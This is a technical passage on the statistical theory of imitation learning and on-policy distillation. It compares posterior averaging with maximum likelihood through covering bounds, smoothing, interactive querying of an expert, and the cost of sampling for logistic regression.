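Suppose a policy gives each action a score $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known vector of ten features with norm at most 1 and $\theta$ is a vector of ten parameters with norm at most 5. This *softmax* policy assigns each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and it uses the same $\theta$ at every step.

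If $\theta$ moves by a distance $t$, each score changes by at most $t$, and so does the logarithm of the normalising sum. Log-probabilities therefore change by at most $2t$, so a set of parameter vectors gives a cover of precision $r$ if every point of the ball is within $r/2$ of one of them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard bound on the size of such a cover, which here is $N(r)\le(1+20/r)^{10}$. A largest possible set of points in the ball that are more than $r/2$ apart is such a cover, because any point it missed could be added to the set. Balls of radius $r/4$ around these points do not overlap and all fit into a ball of radius $5+r/4$, so comparing volumes gives the bound.

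With $H=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the terms added to $K_{\min}$ are:

| $r$ | $\log N(r)$ | $\log N(r)/n$ | $Hr$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 76 | 0.0076 | 1 | 1.0076 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 122 | 0.0122 | 0.01 | 0.0222 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 145 | 0.0145 | 0.001 | 0.0155 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 168 | 0.0168 | 0.0001 | 0.0169 |

A cover that is too coarse is much worse than one that is too fine, because $Hr$ grows in proportion to $r$ while $\log N(r)$ changes only logarithmically. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives $r\approx d/(nH)$ for $d$ parameters, which is $10^{-5}$ here. The sum is then

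$$\frac dn\Big(1+\log\Big(1+\frac{20\,nH}{d}\Big)\Big).$$

The bound therefore grows only logarithmically with the horizon $H$. Increasing the episode length from 100 to 1,000 actions raises it from 0.0155 to 0.0178. If each step had its own ten parameters, the best bound would be about 1.09 for 100 actions and would grow in proportion to $H$.

The term $Hr$ is also larger than necessary when the expert is in the class. Two distributions whose log-probabilities differ by at most $r$ everywhere have a KL divergence of at most $r\tanh(r/2)\le r^2/2$, because the positive and negative differences nearly cancel on average. By the chain rule, the cover then adds at most $Hr^2/2$ over a trajectory. The best precision becomes about 0.003, and the bound falls to 0.0093.

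Di and colleagues run exponential weights on such a cover for a student language model that learns from several teacher models, one per round. The student's target is a mixture of the teachers. They bound its total KL divergence from this target over $T$ rounds by $H\,[d\log(1+2RLT)+1]$, where $R$ limits the norm of the parameters and $L$ is the largest change in log-probability per unit of distance (5 and 2 above). For $T=10{,}000$ and $H=100$, this averages 1.23 per round. The leading factor $H$ can be avoided if the student keeps one response per round and weights policies by the likelihood of whole responses. The responses are then independent draws from the target, so the telescoping argument applies. With $r=1/(TH)$, it gives a bound of $d\log(1+2RLTH)+1$, or 0.017 per round.

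The cover in the table's third row may have up to $10^{63}$ members, too many to compute a posterior over them by enumeration. This size is not a problem when the cover is used only in a proof.

### A continuous prior needs no grid

A posterior with a continuous prior $q$ over $\theta$ avoids choosing a precision at all. The earlier bound for a neighbourhood of policies carries over. For any set $S$ of parameters with prior probability $q(S)$, keeping only $S$ in the average likelihood and applying Jensen's inequality gives

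$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q(\cdot\mid S)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^\theta)\big]+\frac1n\log\frac1{q(S)}.$$

The learner does not need to know $S$. The inequality holds for every set, so the best one determines the guarantee.

In the softmax example, let the prior be uniform on the ball of radius 5, and let $\bar\theta$ be the best parameter vector. Shrink the whole ball towards $\bar\theta$ by a factor $\lambda$. The result stays inside the original ball, even if $\bar\theta$ is on its edge. It has prior probability $\lambda^{d}$, and none of its points is more than $10\lambda$ from $\bar\theta$. Log action probabilities in this set therefore differ from those of $\bar\theta$ by at most $20\lambda$ per step, and the bound is

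$$K_{\min}+20H\lambda+\frac dn\log\frac1\lambda.$$

With $\lambda=d/(20nH)$ this adds 0.0155 to $K_{\min}$, the same amount as the best cover does. A prior on a ball ten times as wide would add another $(d/n)\log 10\approx0.0023$.

For large networks, the prior-mass form can give a far better bound than counting parameters. With a billion weights and ten million trajectories, $d/n$ is 100, so a bound of order $d/n$ in KL is of little use. But many settings of the weights may produce nearly the same policy. If a fraction $e^{-100{,}000}$ of the prior were close to the expert, the second term would be 0.01. The theorem does not establish whether real networks have that much prior mass near a good policy, which is an empirical question.

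### What maximum likelihood needs

A posterior over a finite cover has a good guarantee if at least one policy in the cover is good. Maximum likelihood over the whole class needs a stronger condition, because it can select any policy that by chance fits the demonstrations too well.

Suppose each trip has one junction, the state includes a continuous reading such as the exact time, and no state recurs. The expert turns left half the time. The class contains the expert's policy and, for every finite list of states and turns, a policy that makes the listed turns in the listed states and turns left everywhere else. On any dataset, the policy that lists every recorded state and turn has likelihood 1, so maximum likelihood can choose it. On new trips this policy always turns left, and its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is 0.59, however large $n$ is.

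Yet on average over states, the expert's policy and the policy that always turns left together represent this class perfectly. A posterior over these two policies gives the second zero probability once the recordings contain a right turn.

Theorems about maximum likelihood therefore use *brackets*. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below and one above a group of policies at every state and action. The upper function bounds the likelihood of every policy in the group from above on any dataset, so a union bound over brackets controls the whole class. The logarithm of the number of brackets needed to cover the class is the *bracketing entropy*. A log-ratio cover is a special case, because a policy $\pi$ with neighbour $\pi'$ lies between $e^{-r}\pi'$ and $e^{r}\pi'$. In the example with lists, no small brackets exist, because for any state and any turn, some policy in the class makes that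 turn with certainty.

With a log-ratio cover and the expert in the class, the finite-class proof needs only a small change. Let $\pi'$ be the neighbour of the maximum-likelihood policy $\hat\pi$. Its log-likelihood is at most $nHr$ below that of $\hat\pi$, and so at most $nHr$ below the expert's. The version of the theorem that covers all policies at once, applied to the cover, then gives

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi'},P^{\pi^\star})\;\le\;\frac{2\log(N(r)/\delta)}n+Hr.$$

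The distance from $\pi'$ to $\hat\pi$ is negligible in the softmax example. With $r=2\times10^{-5}$, maximum likelihood has a squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.030 with 95% probability. The general theorem of Foster and colleagues gives a bound of 0.093, and the variant in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which reduces the constant on the logarithm of the cover's size from 6 to 4, gives 0.064. These two bounds are larger partly because they allow one-sided covers and experts outside the class.

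For KL, brackets alone are not enough, because the selected policy may still rule out something the expert does. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2021), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy*, remove this problem by smoothing. They study the prediction of one response from given inputs, which corresponds to imitation with one action per episode. A learned density $\hat f$ becomes

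$$\frac{\hat f+\alpha/K}{1+\alpha},$$

where $K$ is the size of the action space: the number of actions, or the length of the interval when the action is a number. If no density in the class exceeds $B$, the smoothed density is at most a factor $2BK/\alpha$ below the expert's for $\alpha\le1$. The conversion inequality from the first section then applies:

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\Big(2+\log\frac{2BK}\alpha\Big)\big(\mathrm{Hel}^2+2\alpha\big),$$

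where $\mathrm{Hel}^2$ is the squared distance before smoothing. With $\alpha=1/n$, smoothing costs only logarithmic factors.

In an earlier example, the expert turned right at 1% of junctions, and on some datasets of 100 trips maximum likelihood selected the policy that always turns left. With one junction per trip and $\alpha=1/100$, smoothing that policy reduces the KL divergence from infinity to 0.002.

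The upper limit $B$ matters because no learner can predict a very precise action in a situation absent from the recordings. Suppose the expert's steering angle in such a situation could be anywhere in a range of 60 degrees, and the expert is precise to a tenth of a degree. The learner can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the range, which adds $\log 600\approx6.4$ to the log loss. This loss grows without limit as the expert's precision increases.

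### Deterministic policies

If two deterministic policies choose different actions in a state, their log ratio there is infinite. A one-sided cover with members from outside the class does not help when $r<\log 2$. A member within $r$ of both policies would have to give each of the two actions a probability of at least $e^{-r}$, which is more than $1/2$, so the probabilities would sum to more than 1. An infinite class of deterministic policies therefore has no finite log-ratio cover for $r<\log 2$.

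Adding a little uniform noise to each policy makes the log ratios finite. With $A$ actions, each $\pi_h$ becomes $(1-\lambda)\pi_h+\lambda/A$. No action then has a probability below $\lambda/A$, so the log-ratio bound holds with $G=\log(A/\lambda)$. If the class contains the expert's policy, the noise adds at most about $H\lambda$ to that policy's KL divergence. For four actions, $H=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=1/(nH)=10^{-6}$, the noise adds less than 0.0001 and $G$ is 15.2. The factor $2+HG$, which appears in the KL bounds for maximum likelihood but not in the progressive mixture's bound, is then about 1,520.

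Noise alone does not make the cover finite. Suppose a driver gives way whenever the oncoming car is closer than some threshold distance. Two policies with different thresholds disagree completely when the car's distance is between those thresholds, and their log ratio there is about 14.5 even with the noise. But the car may rarely be at such a distance. If a policy disagrees with the driver at a fraction $\kappa$ of junctions, its KL divergence over a trip is about $H(\lambda/2+14.5\,\kappa)$, which is small when $\kappa$ is small.

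A grid of $1/(2\kappa)$ thresholds, spaced so that an equal share of the traffic falls between each pair of neighbours, contains a policy this close to any driver in the class. With the best $\kappa$, about $7\times10^{-8}$, the progressive mixture over the grid has an expected KL of at most 0.0017. The important change is measuring closeness on average over states instead of in the worst state.

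The learner does not know how the states are distributed, so it cannot place this grid in advance. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore split the data. The learner uses the first half of the recorded states to choose a finite set of policies that represents the class well on those states, measured in Hellinger distance. It then smooths these policies and computes their progressive mixture on the second half. For two actions, they obtain an expected KL of order $D(\log n)^2/n$, where $D$ is the *pseudo-dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the class can produce on a finite set of states. The pseudo-dimension is finite for the threshold policies, although they have no finite log-ratio cover.

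### Continuous actions

When the action is a continuous steering angle, a deterministic policy has no density. Two such policies that differ by a thousandth of a degree in every state are as far apart as possible in KL, Hellinger distance and total variation, so log loss does not reflect how similar they are. Whether such small errors stay small over a trip depends on how the car responds.

Normally distributed noise around the chosen angle restores a useful notion of closeness. If two policies use noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and their mean angles differ by at most $t$, their KL divergence is at most $t^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per step. Log ratios are still unbounded, so a two-sided cover does not exist, but a one-sided cover does if its members may use slightly wider noise. A normal density with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ exceeds one with mean $m'$ and a larger variance $\sigma'^2$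 by at most

$$\log\frac{\sigma'}\sigma+\frac{(m-m')^2}{2(\sigma'^2-\sigma^2)}$$

on the log scale. Choosing $\sigma'^2=\sigma^2+\sigma t$ keeps this below $t/\sigma$. To get $r=10^{-5}$, the cover's mean angles must be accurate to a hundred-thousandth of the noise level.

The progressive mixture can use a coarser grid when the expert is in the class, because only the KL divergence matters. For $H=100$, angles accurate to within $0.005\sigma$ add a KL divergence of about 0.001.

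Bounds that rely on smoothing depend only weakly on the noise level. If angles range over 60 degrees and $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the factor $2+\log(2BK/\alpha)$ rises from about 15 to about 20 as the noise level falls from one degree to a hundredth of a degree. When actions are unbounded, Bilodeau and colleagues mix in a fixed distribution with slightly heavier tails instead of a uniform one.

The KL guarantee requires uniform noise, which would be dangerous in a real car's steering. Leaving the noise out of the final policy changes the probability of any event by at most $H\lambda$ (0.0001 in the example with four actions).

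### Rich classes

In the softmax example, $\log N(r)$ grows only like $\log(1/r)$ as $r$ shrinks, because the class has a fixed number of parameters. It grows like a power of $1/r$ for larger classes, such as the class of all policies whose action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Bilodeau and colleagues find the best possible rate for such *nonparametric* classes when the expert is in the class and each episode has one action. If the logarithm of the number of policies needed for Hellinger precision $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-p}$, the best expected KL is of order $n^{-2/(p+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate comes from balancing the squared precision $\epsilon^2$ against $\epsilon^{-p}/n$, and their smoothed progressive mixture achieves it.

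Smoothed maximum likelihood achieves the same rate for $p\le2$ if the bracketing entropy also grows like $\epsilon^{-p}$. For larger $p$, the guaranteed rate is only $n^{-1/p}$. The table shows how many times more data each rate requires to reduce the error tenfold.

| $p$ | Progressive mixture over a cover | Maximum likelihood over the whole class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
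| 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

Maximum likelihood does learn at the slower rate for some classes. For any chosen $p>2$, Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a class with two actions and a single number as the state. Each policy in the class has similar action probabilities in nearby states, and every probability lies between 7/16 and 9/16. The class contains the expert's policy, which chooses each action with probability 1/2 in every state. Maximum likelihood still fits the random fluctuations in the recordings, and its squared Hellinger distance from the expert's policy shrinks only like $n^{-1/p}$, up to logarithms.

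Unlike the earlier weaknesses, this one comes from searching an infinite class. Rare actions play no role, because no log ratio in the class exceeds 0.26, and the loss appears in Hellinger distance as well as in KL. Replacing the class with a suitable finite cover improves maximum likelihood, which then reaches the best rate here by the finite-class theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues note that it is unknown whether this approach is optimal in general, and that building the cover removes the computational advantage of maximum likelihood.

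The rate also depends on how close the expert comes to being deterministic. If there are two actions and their probabilities are Lipschitz in a single state variable, the best rate is $n^{-2/3}$ when the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and $n^{-1/2}$ when they may reach them. The second rate is slower because a small change to a probability near 0 affects Hellinger distance much more than the same change to a probability far from 0. The rate also slows as the number of state variables grows. With ten of them and probabilities that may reach 0 and 1, it is $n^{-1/11}$, so halving the error takes about two thousand times as much data.

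Structured policy classes can avoid this growth with dimension. For normally distributed actions whose mean is linear in the features, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of features, even infinitely many, if the norms of the features and parameters are bounded. This rate is better than the parametric rate $d/n$ when the number of parameters $d$ exceeds about $\sqrt n$.

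For long episodes, rich classes lose the mild dependence on $H$ seen in the softmax example. Foster and colleagues point out that the dependence can become polynomial, and they leave the best exponent open. In KL, the earlier arguments nearly settle it for classes with one shared rule and probabilities away from 0 and 1. If $\log N(r)$ grows like $r^{-p}$ and the expert is in the class, balancing $Hr^2/2$ against $r^{-p}/n$ gives the progressive mixture an error of order

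$$H^{p/(p+2)}\,n^{-2/(p+2)}.$$

When the states at all steps are independent draws, the data are $nH$ independent observations. Applying the one-step lower bound of Bilodeau and colleagues at each of the $H$ steps then gives the same expression up to logarithms. For $p=4$, the error grows like $H^{2/3}$, so an episode ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many trajectories to reach the same KL.

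## What can a posterior do when the learner may ask the expert?

Every guarantee so far is for learning from recordings made before the learner acts. If the recordings contain no foggy trip, the learner has to guess what the expert does in fog, whether the learner picks one policy or averages several. A learner that can still reach the expert can ask instead. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use the posterior to decide when to ask.

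In this setting, the learner acts in one endless sequence, the environment never resets, and a policy may depend on the whole history $h$. At each step, either the learner or the expert chooses the action.

### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

The posterior counts only the actions that the expert chose:

$$w(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\;q(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{expert chose }a_k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k).$$

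The learner therefore never treats its own choices as evidence about the expert. It ranks the policies by posterior weight and calls a policy *plausible* if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of itself and all policies ranked above it. It then takes each action with probability equal to the lowest that any plausible policy gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder, $\theta$, is the probability that the learner asks the expert to act.

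Suppose driver A turns left 80% of the time and driver B 50%, with equal prior weights and $\alpha=0.01$, and the expert is A. Both drivers are plausible at first, so the learner turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.3. Once the expert's answers are included, the car turns left with probability $0.5+0.3\times0.8=0.74$ and right with probability 0.26, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 if the expert drove.

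Each answer raises the log odds of A against B by 0.193 on average. B stops being plausible once its weight falls below 0.01, which takes about 24 questions over about 80 junctions. After that, the minima are A's probabilities, and the learner never asks again.

An unlucky run of answers could eliminate A instead, and the learner would then copy B forever. The probability of this is at most $\alpha/q(\pi^\star)$, here 2%. When answers come from the expert, the reciprocal of the expert policy's posterior weight does not rise on average. It starts at $1/q(\pi^\star)$, so by a version of Markov's inequality for sequences, the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/q(\pi^\star)$.

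### How much asking, and how much risk

Cohen and colleagues assume that the class is finite or countable and contains the expert's policy. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{q(\pi^\star)}+12\Big).$$

The cube arises because the squared disagreement between plausible policies has a finite sum over the steps at which the learner sees the expert act, which happens only with probability $\theta_t$. Under the bound, the learner may never stop asking, but the expected number of questions in the first $t$ steps is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$, so questions become rarer.

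The guarantee about events starts from a single step. While the expert's policy is plausible, the learner's own probability for any action is at most the expert's. Asking adds at most $\theta_t$ times the expert's probability, so no action becomes more than $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as under the expert. In the example, a right turn reaches this limit, since $0.26=1.3\times0.2$. These factors multiply over time. Let $P(B)$ be the probability of an event $B$ within $t$ steps when the expert acts throughout, and let $p$ be the probability that it happens under the learner while the expert's policy stays plausible. If the environment and the expert react to actions without regard to who chose them, then

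$$P(B)\;\ge\;p\,\exp\!\big(-(t^2s/p)^{1/3}\big).$$

For very rare events, $p$ is therefore at most about $t^2s/(\log\tfrac1{P(B)})^3$. An event that is impossible under the expert is also impossible under the learner, unless the learner has discarded the expert's policy, which is unlikely. The bound does not involve a loss function, so it also applies to disasters whose harm has no known limit.

The bound is weak for events that are merely unlikely. In the two-driver example, $s$ is 120 million, while the actual sum of cubes is about 2. Over a hundred junctions, the bound on $p$ is below 1 only if $P(B)$ is below $e^{-10{,}600}$. Even a hundred right turns in a row are far more likely than that, with probability $e^{-161}$ under driver A.

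The dependence on the prior weight is much worse than for averaging. The progressive mixture's guarantee contains $\log(1/q(\pi^\star))$, whereas $s$ grows at least like $q(\pi^\star)^{-4}$ because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $q(\pi^\star)$. One class that Cohen and colleagues suggest contains every computable policy, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. A policy with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ adds 69 to the mixture's bound and multiplies $s$ by more than $2^{400}$. They do not know whether a better dependence is possible. They suggest questioning the expert continuously at first, after which the expert's policy usually has a much larger weight, unless many rivals behave almost identically.

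The assumption about the class is also hard to satisfy, because a class with real-valued parameters is uncountable and a finite cover of it usually misses the expert's exact policy. Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the class contains only a close approximation to that policy.

Their simulation went far better than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients, and a client leaves once the choices clearly fail to match their tastes. The class has 531,441 policies and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked the expert 487 times on average, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 times a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. With equal prior weights, $s$ would be about $2\times10^{50}$. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of one choice of features ranged from 0.11 to 0.44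 across the plausible policies. The learner used the lowest value, 0.11, which was half the true probability.

### When plausible policies disagree

In the fog example, one policy turns left with probability 0.99 and the other turns right with probability 0.99. If neither has been tested, a learner does the following at the first foggy junction:

| | Left | Right | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
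| Pick one policy (here the left-turning one) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

With $\alpha=0.001$, two matching answers eliminate the wrong policy, and the learner then drives on alone.

The minimum also protects the learner against policies with little posterior weight. Suppose a rival with posterior weight 1% always turns into closed roads, which the expert always avoids. Over a hundred such junctions, a learner that follows a per-step average with fixed weights enters a closed road at least once with probability 63%. A learner that uses the minimum never enters one, because it asks the expert at the first such junction and the answer eliminates the rival. But one eccentric policy can trigger a question even when policies with 99% of the posterior weight agree. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the learner less likely to discard the expert's policy,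 but it keeps more such rivals plausible.

### An expert who slips

Two papers from June 2026 examine when interaction beats maximum likelihood on fixed recordings. Sriraman and colleagues study the expert described earlier, who slips with probability $\eta$ at each step. Suppose any slip gets the driver lost, and two candidate policies differ only at the last of a hundred junctions. At a slip rate of 20%, about one recorded trip in four billion reaches that junction. If the learner does the driving, it does not slip, so it reaches the junction on every trip and can ask the expert which way to go. The answer may be a slip, but a few answers are enough to tell the candidates apart.

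For deterministic policies and known noise, maximum likelihood needs a number of recordings of order

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

to bring the squared Hellinger distance from the slip-free expert down to $\varepsilon$. Sriraman and colleagues show that no method limited to recordings can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case.

Their interactive learner, NAIL, is a posterior average. In each round it completes a trip using the per-step average, and the expert names an action $a'_h$ for every state $s_h$ on the way. With $\pi_\eta$ denoting $\pi$ with slips added, NAIL multiplies the weight of $\pi$ by

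$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^H\pi_{\eta,h}(a'_h\mid s_h)\Big)^{1/H}.$$

At the end it returns the average from a randomly chosen round. The power $1/H$ is a strong form of tempering. The telescoping proof for the progressive mixture fails for per-step averages over a shared class, but Hölder's inequality repairs it at this power, at the cost of a factor $H$ in the total log loss. The result holds for any policies and any known noise:

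$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Hel}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

NAIL thus needs on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/((1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. Some problems, even with only two policies, require at least a constant times $\eta H/((1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds from any interactive learner.

If the expert is deterministic, a second learner works without knowing the noise distribution. It needs only an upper limit on the slip rate and an upper limit $\rho$ on the probability that the noise assigns to any one action. It reweights policies by how often they match the expert's answers, then chooses an action by weighted vote rather than by averaging. Its bound has no factor of $H$.

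For a thousand deterministic policies, 100 actions per episode, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the formulas give the following numbers of trajectories, leaving out constants:

| Slip rate | Maximum likelihood on recordings | NAIL | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14,000 | 8 million | 77 |
| 20% | 600 billion | 11 million | 110 |

The posterior average has a better guarantee than maximum likelihood only when the expert's slip rate is above roughly 11%. With an expert who never slips, the same formulas imply that NAIL needs $H^2/\varepsilon$ times as many trajectories as maximum likelihood, a factor of 100,000 here.

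Sriraman and colleagues train neural networks by gradient descent, so their experiments do not test posterior averaging. In one task, a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out the running sums. The noisy teacher replaces each digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after its first error it writes only random digits. About 0.3% of its recordings contain no errors. Log-loss training on three million of these recordings failed, while two interactive methods reached perfect accuracy. With clean recordings, log-loss training learned fastest.

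Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its own text and the teacher scores it, also failed with the noisy teacher, so interaction alone was not enough. In the methods that succeeded, the student always wrote its most probable digit. This suits the noise model, because the teacher answers at random once the student has made an error. The recordings-only baseline was weaker than the estimator in the theorem, because it fitted the noisy data without modelling the noise.

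### An expert whom the learner cannot copy

Recordings can also be of little use because the learner cannot do what the expert does. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with one action per episode, so errors cannot build up over a long horizon, and measures success by reward instead of distance from the expert.

Suppose the expert almost always takes a toll road that the learner's vehicle may not use. On one trip in $C$, the expert takes a side road instead. Each destination has two side roads, one of which is a dead end that the expert never takes. Every trip that arrives scores 1, so the best policy in the class scores as well as the expert. But the recordings rarely show which side road is right. In the worst case, any learner that uses $n$ recordings falls short of the best policy's expected score by at least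 a constant times

$$\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{n}\Big\}.$$

In general, $C$ is the largest ratio of the best policy's action probabilities to the expert's. The bound covers posterior averages, because a mixture of policies that never use the toll road never uses it either. It does not cover a learner free to take the toll road, which would always arrive. (Without smoothing, maximum likelihood and the posterior are not even defined here, since every policy in the class gives a toll-road trip probability zero.)

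The interactive learner of Zhang and colleagues can propose an action and see the probability the expert gives it. In this example, one question per destination is enough, since the answer is $1/C$ for the right side road and 0 for the dead end. For their general guarantee, the learner samples actions from a starting policy, asks for the expert's probability of each, and estimates how highly the expert would rate every policy in the class. It then picks the policy with the best estimate after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, so it uses neither maximum likelihood nor a posterior average.

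With ten destinations, a starting policy that chooses evenly between side roads, and 10,000 questions, the guarantee is an expected score of at least 0.87 with 95% probability, whatever $C$ is. If $C$ is a million, a learner with 10,000 recordings scores about 0.5. The gain comes from seeing the expert's probabilities. When each episode has one action, an expert who answers with only an action gives the learner no more information than another recording would.

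Actions that the expert rates highly do not always earn high reward. Zhang and colleagues split the expert's rating of an action into $\alpha$ times the reward plus a remainder, where $\alpha$ now measures how strongly the rating is linked to reward. Suppose a policy's average rating is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and no policy rated this highly exceeds the highest-reward policy on the remainder by more than $\delta$. Then the policy's reward is at most $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below the highest possible. This bound follows from rearranging the definitions, but an imitation learner cannot check the condition on the remainder because it lacks the rewards.

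An example in which actions are points in the plane illustrates the role of reward. The expert's actions are normally distributed around $(-2,2)$, and an action scores 1 if its second coordinate is positive. A learner that must centre its actions on the vertical axis centres them at $(0,2)$ and scores 0.977 on average, the same as the expert, although the total variation distance between them is 0.68. A learner restricted to the diagonal centres its actions at $(0,0)$ and scores 0.5 on average. Maximum likelihood with plenty of recordings would choose the same two policies, so the example shows why reward matters but doesn't show that interaction helps.

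In their language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues first created experts by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model, so the student was capable of matching them. On three arithmetic and mathematics tasks, log-loss training on recordings did match these experts, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Log-loss training fell well short when the recordings came from a much stronger model or from worked solutions.

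The choice of expert also mattered for interactive training. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 25.0% on problems from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised this score to 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter expert and to 27.1% with another.

None of these experiments uses the same out-of-reach expert to train a student both interactively and from recordings. Sriraman and colleagues make that comparison with a 270-million-parameter student and a one-billion-parameter teacher that solves 60% of a set of school mathematics problems. All four interactive methods clearly beat log-loss training on the teacher's recordings, and the best two raised the student's score from 9% to about 40%.

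## Can the posterior average be computed, and what have experiments found?

If the policy class is a finite list, the two methods need almost the same computation. Both compute the probability that each policy assigns to every recorded action. With a thousand policies and ten thousand trips of 100 junctions each, that is a billion probabilities. Maximum likelihood then keeps only the policy with the highest likelihood, while posterior averaging keeps a weight for every policy.

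When the policy class is too large to list, maximum likelihood can still follow the gradient of the log-likelihood without evaluating most of the policies. Posterior averaging requires a sum over all policies for an exact answer, or at least random draws from the posterior for an approximate one.

### Softmax policies with two actions

For the ten-parameter softmax policies in the earlier example, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the parameter vector $\theta$, so gradient ascent finds the maximum. With a normal prior, or a uniform prior on a ball, the posterior density is *log-concave*, meaning its logarithm is concave. It has a single peak, so a sampler that moves uphill with some added noise cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

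Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) studied the two-action version in *Logistic Regression*. With one action per episode, this is ordinary logistic regression. Let $d$ be the number of parameters, let $B$ limit the norm of $\theta$, and let feature vectors have norm at most 1. If the posterior average predicts each recording before seeing it, its total log loss exceeds that of the best $\theta$ by at most order $d\log(Bn)$. The progressive mixture's expected KL is therefore at most $K_{\min}$ plus a term of order $d\log(Bn)/n$. Foster, Kale and colleagues note that Kakade and Ng's 2005 analysis of Bayesian averaging gives the same rate, and prove that no learner can avoid the $\log B$.

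Proper learners have weaker known guarantees, of order $B/\sqrt n$ or $d\,e^B\log n/n$ for the same excess. Hazan and colleagues proved in 2014 that any proper learner can have a total excess of order $\sqrt n$ once $B$ is at least of order $\log n$. Leaving out constants, that is 0.001 per recording for a million recordings. By comparison, for the same number of recordings with $d=10$ and $B=20$, the prior-mass argument from the section on infinite classes bounds the progressive mixture's excess by 0.00016 per recording.

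The reason is again that the class is not convex. Suppose the state is a single number. A policy turns left 75% of the time when this number is 0.1 only if $\theta\approx11$, and it then turns left more than 99.99% of the time when the number is 1. An equal mixture of the policies with $\theta=0$ and $\theta=50$ turns left about 75% of the time in both states, which no single $\theta$ can do.

The earlier bounds for maximum likelihood depend on the log-ratio bound $G$ (here about $B$) rather than on $e^B$, because they allow a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ on $K_{\min}$. When the expert is in the class, $K_{\min}=0$ and maximum likelihood over the ball has a KL of order $B\,d\log(Bn)/n$. The exponential appears when the expert is outside the class and the learner must approach the best policy at rate $1/n$, with a factor of exactly 1 on $K_{\min}$. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems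 and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) proves lower bounds of this kind for proper learners as $n$ grows, and shows that they do not apply to the posterior average.

Improper learners retain some advantage when the expert is in the class. For states spread evenly over a sphere, *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) gives a polynomial-time improper learner whose error is of order $(d+\log n)\log n/n$, regardless of the norm of the expert's $\theta$. Proper learners cannot avoid dependence on this norm.

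### What the sampling costs

Foster, Kale and colleagues proved that their average can be computed in polynomial time but called the algorithm impractical. Later papers put its running time at order $B^{18}n^{37}$. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) reduces this to about $B^3n^5$ with the same statistical guarantee. It replaces the uniform prior on a ball with a normal prior, so the sampler no longer has to stay inside a boundary, and it starts each round's sampling from the previous round's draws.

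The $n^5$ comes from $n$ rounds, about $n^3$ draws in each round, and about $B^3n$ sampler steps for each draw. For $B=5$ and ten thousand recordings, that is still about $10^{22}$ steps, counting each gradient evaluation as one step, although the gradient sums over all recordings so far. The many draws are needed to estimate the predicted probabilities accurately enough for log loss. A learner that only has to act can follow a single draw for each episode, which takes about $B^3n^2$ steps, or $10^{10}$ here. Its behaviour then differs in total variation from that of the exact average by at most the sampler's error.

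The same sampler works for long episodes in which every step shares one $\theta$, since the posterior just has $nH$ factors instead of $n$. The average it samples still has an approximation factor of order $H$ in squared Hellinger distance, so the sampler does not contradict the hardness result for experts outside the class.

*Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi, 2020) avoids sampling. For each new state, its method, AIOLI, refits $\theta$ to quadratic approximations of the past losses plus the losses for both possible actions in the new state. These added losses move an overconfident prediction towards even odds. Because the fitted $\theta$ depends on the state, the resulting policy is outside the class.

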